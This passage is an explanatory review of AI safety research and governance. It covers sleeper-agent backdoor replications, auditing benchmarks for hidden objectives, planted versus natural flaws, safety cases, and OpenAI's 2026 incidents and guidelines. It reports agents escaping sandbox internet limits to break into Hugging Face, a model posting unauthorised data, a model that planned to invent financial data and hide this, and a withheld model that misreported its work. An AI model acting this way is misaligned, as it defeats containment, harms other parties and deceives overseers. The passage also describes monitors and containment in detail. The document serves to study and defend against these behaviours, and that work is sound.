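|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Hubinger and colleagues found that reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove, but the replicators found the opposite. Changing only the optimiser also changed whether helpful answers worked. Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoor from three more models that other people had built.

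The replicators worked with Llama, while the original models were versions of Claude. They predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoor from the original models too, but they don't claim that the original paper was wrong. Damaging a model badly enough can also remove a backdoor, so they checked general ability and found that their training had reduced it a fair amount. The 2024 result still holds for the models and training methods in the original experiment, but it doesn't establish that safety training in general fails to remove backdoors.

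### Auditing games and AuditBench

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model, which predicts human ratings during RLHF, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

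Simple tricks sometimes got the original model to reveal information about the errors it exploited. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that this happened in 1.2% of samples when auditors had the model write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it complete a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. The company also used methods from the game in later audits of its commercial models.

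Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but they all examined the same model, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess.

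The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then submits ten guesses about its flaw. It succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
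| User messages written by the model, with help from the helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, with help from the helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

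The last two tools made the agent worse. After the "honesty" changes, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent relied too heavily on Petri's summaries and explored less when it had them. A tool can therefore reveal useful evidence in a demonstration and still make an audit less successful.

The agent's success sometimes depended on which tool it used. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, which the agent rarely noticed through chat alone. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

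Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a model that has none. The decoys in the sandbagging game showed how much such false accusations can matter. AuditBench also makes success easier by allowing the auditor ten guesses.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Planted flaws may be a poor guide to natural ones, just as many drugs that cure mice fail in people. Planted flaws could be easier to find, because researchers usually create them by briefly training a model on one narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces. They could also be harder to find. For example, Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in a chain of thought that someone could read.

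AuditBench's success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaws. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents describing their behaviour. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which were trained on example conversations and had stronger training against revealing the behaviour. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

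But those groups may also have differed in how strongly they showed the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, and 16.3% of the time in models that had picked up the quirk by imitating those models' answers. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers blended the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training, which is probably more like how natural flaws arise.

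This suggests that planted flaws are often too easy. However, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that careless planting can also make a flaw harder to find. They examined 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and found that the training had damaged the models' conversation and reasoning. When they retrained the models by a gentler method, one tool for reading internal activity tended to improve most where general ability had recovered most. They also suggest averaging the flawed model's weights with those of the original:

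new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × flawed weights.

A *q* of 1 keeps the whole flaw and all the damage, and a *q* of 0 removes both. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps the flaw but leaves the model otherwise normal.

Both groups argue that researchers should keep using planted flaws but build them more carefully. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every technique on models built in several ways. A technique that works on only one kind is probably detecting the planting method, though even one that works on all of them could fail on natural flaws.

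Researchers can also test techniques on natural flaws that someone has already found. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, do both. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let the training change only a small share of the available weights. A model that already tends to behave that way should need less change to show it openly. They calculate

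*R* = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training).

The method distinguished five models with planted flaws from matching controls, which ten prompting tricks could not do. The researchers then tried it on a version of Qwen that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but none that make the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights free to change, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

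That answers the objection better than any number of planted flaws would, but it covers only a few behaviours. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Three further checks

A team whose technique has passed these experiments should next test whether the effect survives more training. This is a realistic test because companies routinely fine-tune models again after safety training. In the Sleeper Agents replication, training the larger models to talk like pirates seemed to remove the backdoor, but it came back when they were trained to talk normally again. In some runs that trained models on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later in the same run. A developer who measured at the low point would have reported a success.

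Another check, called ablation, is to remove the part of a technique that supposedly makes it work and see whether the effect goes away. Suppose a team thinks its refusal training works because each example explains why the request is dangerous. It could train a second copy of the model with the explanations replaced by irrelevant text of the same length. If that copy refuses just as reliably, the explanations weren't the cause.

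*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that the obvious explanation for a technique's apparent success can be misleading. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. A few good examples seemed to cure this almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length, which largely explained the rapid cure. When the researchers equalised the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

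The last check is whether someone else can reproduce the result. Replicators seldom have the same model, so a failure can be hard to interpret. Sheshadri and Gupta's team rebuilt the model from the 2025 auditing game using Llama and tried the two tricks that had exposed the original 100 times each, but the tricks revealed almost nothing. At the first trick's original success rate of 1.2%, 100 failures in a row would happen about 30% of the time, so that result could easily be bad luck. At the second trick's original rate of 11.4%, this would almost never happen, so the second trick was less effective on the new model.

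The team had also changed the training method, so it is unclear whether the base model or the training made the difference. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original study, which makes this work less independent than the Sleeper Agents replication. But they published the model and its training data, so outsiders can now find out which change mattered.

### Safer, or just more capable?

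A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting such a gain as progress on safety. The study combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general ability, then compared 26 chat models' rankings on this measure with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. All the safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

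| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
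| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Suppose a company releases a larger model with a new honesty technique, and its TruthfulQA score rises from 60% to 70%. The extra size could account for the whole improvement. As a control, the company needs to train the same larger model without the technique. A similar gain on the sycophancy benchmark would be stronger evidence for the technique, because more capable models tended to do worse on that benchmark.

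An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may cause fewer accidents. But the improvement can't be credited to the safety technique. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. If it can't find the "send" button, it will never send a harmful message. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tries to separate safety from incompetence in agents that operate phones. Across eight models, general ability had a correlation of only 0.24 with the paper's conditional safety score, but 0.91 with another measure from the same tests. With so few models, though, the 0.24 is uncertain. If they were a random sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

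These correlations also change as new models appear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between general ability and its misalignment measure in 21 models. Adding 19 newer models weakened it to −0.16. The figures in *Safetywashing* come from models released by 2024, so a developer who wants to rely on one of those benchmarks today would have to measure its correlation again.

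## What would a full argument for trusting a safety technique contain?

Showing that a technique is safe to rely on takes more than tests, audits and replications. Someone also has to explain how the results support that conclusion and what else must be true for it to hold. In many dangerous industries, engineers set out this explanation in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and engineers now also write them for cars, hospitals, offshore platforms and tall buildings.

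### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about what is safe, in what setting and to what degree. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that are easier to check, and evidence supports each of these. The safety case also lists the assumptions behind the argument and the doubts that would defeat it if they proved justified.

It is easy to present evidence for a safety claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline for doing this when it treats test results as direct support for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A model can fail a hacking test because it can't hack, because it refused, or because the testers gave it poor instructions. The results support the claim only if someone rules out the last two explanations.

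Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, so that a reviewer can trace how each test result supports the conclusion. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in the most common notation for these diagrams.

### A safety case for refusal training

Suppose a company wants to use the refusal-trained model from the first section in a text-only chat service, with a separate screen that checks each answer. The company claims that, at current usage, the service will give someone detailed help with a biological weapon less than once a year. The figures here are invented.

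| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop ordinary dangerous requests | No failures on 30,000 held-out requests written by outsiders | The judge missed harmful answers, or real requests are different |
| The safeguards stop people who are trying to defeat them (**current evidence cannot support this**) | Paid testers found no way through in 2,000 hours | Attackers spend more time, or have better tools, than the testers |
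| Every answer passes through the screen | A proof about the software that connects the model to the user | Another route to the model that nobody listed |
| The model in use is the one the company tested | A code computed from the weights, which changes if any weight does | Someone changed the system prompt without repeating the tests |

The evidence on ordinary requests is adequate if its assumptions hold. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 0.01%. If the service receives ten such requests a day, or 3,650 a year, the company can expect at most about 0.4 failures a year.

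The evidence on attackers is far too weak. If testers find ways past the safeguards at random and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without a discovery would let the company be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/2,000, or 0.0015 per hour. But 500 people who each spend ten hours a week attacking the service put in 260,000 hours a year, and at that rate they could make up to 390 discoveries. To lower that limit to one discovery a year, the company would need 780,000 hours of testing without a discovery. Even that would be weak evidence, because attackers learn from each other and work differently from hired testers.

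The company could instead make a claim that it can support, for example that experts usually need more than a week to find a way past the safeguards and that its staff will notice and respond within a day. It would then have to decide whether this is safe enough. A safety case is useful here because it shows the weak step to whoever makes the decision. A report that only listed 30,000 refusals and 2,000 hours of attacks could look much more convincing without showing that step.

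The overall claim is also less certain than any of the claims that support it. If the company is 95% confident in each of the four, and the doubts about them are unrelated, its confidence that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%.

### Adapting safety cases to frontier AI

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They count design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew what these explanations, called safety cases, would look like.

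Anthropic tried to outline some the same year, in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. (ASL-4 is one of the company's levels of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models.) The sketches concern a model capable of doing serious damage by sabotage. The first is an argument, based on the model's internal activity, that it isn't plotting anything. The second is that the safeguards around the model would stop it if it tried, and the third is that training gave it no reason to try. Anthropic acknowledged that the sketches rely on assumptions that researchers would still have to establish.

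Feakins and colleagues, who write from the older tradition of safety engineering, think AI alignment researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the method. Their main complaint is that this work concentrates on deployment, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. In aviation, they point out, engineers judge an engine's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design as well as by its tests. A safety case should therefore begin before development does, and engineers should keep revising it until they retire the system.

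This complaint fits some of their targets better than others. In another early proposal, Joshua Clymer and his colleagues said explicitly that they were focusing on deployment decisions. Buhl and colleagues included development in their definition and discussed later stages, though only briefly.

Feakins and colleagues also object to limiting the analysis to catastrophes, which Clymer's group defined as events that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A misunderstood goal is already a hazard before the damage reaches that level, and sycophancy can harm people psychologically without causing a catastrophe. Engineers would record both in a hazard log, which lists each hazard and who is responsible for reducing it.

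In their example, Feakins and colleagues start with the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They examine two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction. For each, they ask what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, use RLHF because some will remain, and add further safety training because RLHF is imperfect. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts the remaining risk.

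Feakins and colleagues don't solve the problem of determined attackers. Engineers can cite an engine's design as evidence because they have theories that connect the design to performance. AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do, so a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence.

Accepting the remaining risk is also harder for AI. British engineers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further precautions would cost far more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues note that if an AI system has even a tiny chance of destroying humanity, the severity of the harm seems infinite. They suggest that the British principle eases this difficulty, but it doesn't do so by itself, because no precaution costs too much if it reduces the chance of an infinite harm.

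### When the authors already believe the system is safe

In September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm this and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

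Nancy Leveson, whose history of exploding boilers appeared earlier, argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages this mistake. Engineers who are asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends asking them to show that the system is unsafe, so that they look for hazards, though they may still fail to find one.

Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", to keep people's attention on what could go wrong. Clymer's group later proposed that reviewers read the developer's safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the AI system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That is a weak argument against the idea. Whatever the developer calls its report, a second team with enough time, access and authority could catch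 mistakes that the developer has an interest in missing.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing safety cases harms how people think, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is an old concern, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They recommend writing the safety case while the risks are being identified and reduced, so that it can still change the design. This would probably have helped with the Nimrod only if somebody had also been willing to question whether its long record of flights showed it was safe.

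### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test got around restrictions on their internet access. They then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the company's "most severe" to date.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" and was using smaller runs to get it.

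In September, Altman said that OpenAI now writes safety cases before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he thought the industry's older safety frameworks had dealt mainly with releasing finished models and paid too little attention to developing them. Feakins and colleagues had made much the same criticism of AI safety cases. Altman went further at the UN Security Council, saying that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

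OpenAI also began publishing reports of unexpected behaviour even when it caused no harm. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes the first six, from 16 September. In one, a model that wanted a source to cite posted research data online, which nobody had authorised. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases did not show how common such behaviour was, but they can still disprove a claim that it never happens.

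On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home's *OpenAI Discloses a Close Call with an Out-of-Control Model* (in Chinese). The assumption that agents in a sandbox could not get online had now failed twice in about ten weeks.

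David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, quit and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that releasing models and then learning from what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and that with systems this capable "the time for trial and error is over". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'* reports that he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where no single human mistake can cause a disaster. He also thinks they need new science, because current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release.

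### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI published its first guidelines for these safety cases on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes how the company controls risk in research, in use by its own staff and after release.

| | September guidelines | November post |
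|---|---|---|
| **What evidence is required?** | A structured safety argument before each frontier run, covering the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring | A safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release |
| **Who approves?** | The research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto | OpenAI may consult its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision |
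| **What stops a run?** | The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time | The run stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can stop any research model's output within 35 seconds |

The September guidelines begin with the training material. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that AI agents and people should both check this material, and that graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, which is the rule Anthropic accidentally broke. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which they will block further progress.

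For containment, OpenAI recommends using saved copies of the models it is training to attack its own sandboxes and every service a model could reach from inside them. By November, it was doing this continuously, with teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet or contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. It had also stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training. The attacks are adaptive tests of the assumption that failed in July and September.

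The guidelines call for monitoring with high recall, which means catching nearly all harmful actions. This usually produces many false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 99 of the harmful ones but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff will receive about 1,100 alerts, of which only 9% are real. A rule that pauses the run when nobody responds prevents staff from ignoring alerts, but a tired employee can acknowledge an alert without investigating it.

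Staff can stop a research model's output without relying on the experiment's own software, because the control is part of the system that runs the models. The 35-second limit starts when someone gives the order. In that time, 500 agents that each act every five seconds can take another 3,500 actions, on top of whatever they did before anyone noticed a problem.

Several of the guidelines make it harder to repeat the mistakes behind the Nimrod safety case. OpenAI asks for dissents as "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. *OpenAI Proposes Safety Guidelines for Frontier AI Training* (Phoenix News, 2026, in Chinese) adds that the managers in charge should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Staff should keep records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. If a model turns out to be misaligned, staff should be able to find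 everything it was used for, including any training data it wrote or graded. Being able to trace this would have helped when OpenAI was trying to find out how its models' goblins had spread.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes the difficulty to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft manufacturer can use decades of evidence about similar wings and engines, but a more capable AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so evidence about the predecessor may no longer apply. This justifies caution about any safety case for a new model, including OpenAI's own. A safety case should still contain strong evidence about the parts that are well understood, such as network settings and the software that records what agents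 do.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most capable public model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model had got worse in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train better models from the same base model.

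The decision compares well with OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, because this time the company had tests for the behaviour that mattered and acted on them. It was also relatively easy to justify, since OpenAI only had to see that the new model was worse than the old one, not show that either was safe enough. Altman described it as the normal course of business, because users wouldn't have liked the model. A similar decision will be harder when a model is popular, profitable and probably unsafe.

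Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* for withholding the model and being open about it. He thinks carrying out the guidelines in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but he doesn't believe it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list of known risks can't cover risks that its writers didn't imagine.

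He suggests that more people should be able to veto a run, including the board and members of the technical staff, because the three people who can do so now all belong to the same level of management. He also suggests that OpenAI record an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This would improve the evidence considerably, because a company that counts only successful escapes can't distinguish a model that tries 1,000 times and fails from one that never tries.

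### Letting outsiders test the claims

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that a six-person team from Apollo will spend four months testing:

1. Training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not get them to do so.
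3. The models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

Together these claims come close to a safety case, and the last one supports two of the others. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable signs, clean tests and a clean record of internal use are much weaker evidence. Apollo therefore needs to examine the last claim especially closely.

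Apollo will publish two reports, including any questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may describe what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

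An assessor that depends on a company for access may still hesitate to embarrass it. But this arrangement partly implements Leveson's remedy, because outside assessors can look for evidence against the company's claims and readers can see the limits of the assessors' access.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company published the essay "People must remain in control of the future". According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and these limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. If every company followed the same standard, a cautious company would not fall behind by waiting.

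OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to define the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th of *N* word fragments that actually appeared, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*).

For example, a model that gives one fragment a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A lower score means better predictions, and OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

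Companies would have to use the same text to compare their perplexity scores, and some models may become more capable without getting better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI's September guidelines cover, can have this effect. Perplexity also measures ability, not safety, so it can show when a company needs to produce evidence but not whether the evidence is good enough.

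For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the evidence to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This makes sense because a developer that can't monitor a model will struggle to support most other claims about it. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not said where the first threshold lies or what would count as passing. Until it specifies both, two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

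Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the same day. He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the idea, Congress would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety research.

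The company has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress wasn't satisfactory by then.

A waiting period is easier to enforce than a requirement for convincing evidence, because checking it only requires counting days. It gives researchers time to find problems but doesn't ensure they will. The agency that can extend the wait would have to make the difficult decision of whether to do so, and would need some standard for judging a model's safety.

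In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei assumes good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects large companies to write the rules to suit themselves.
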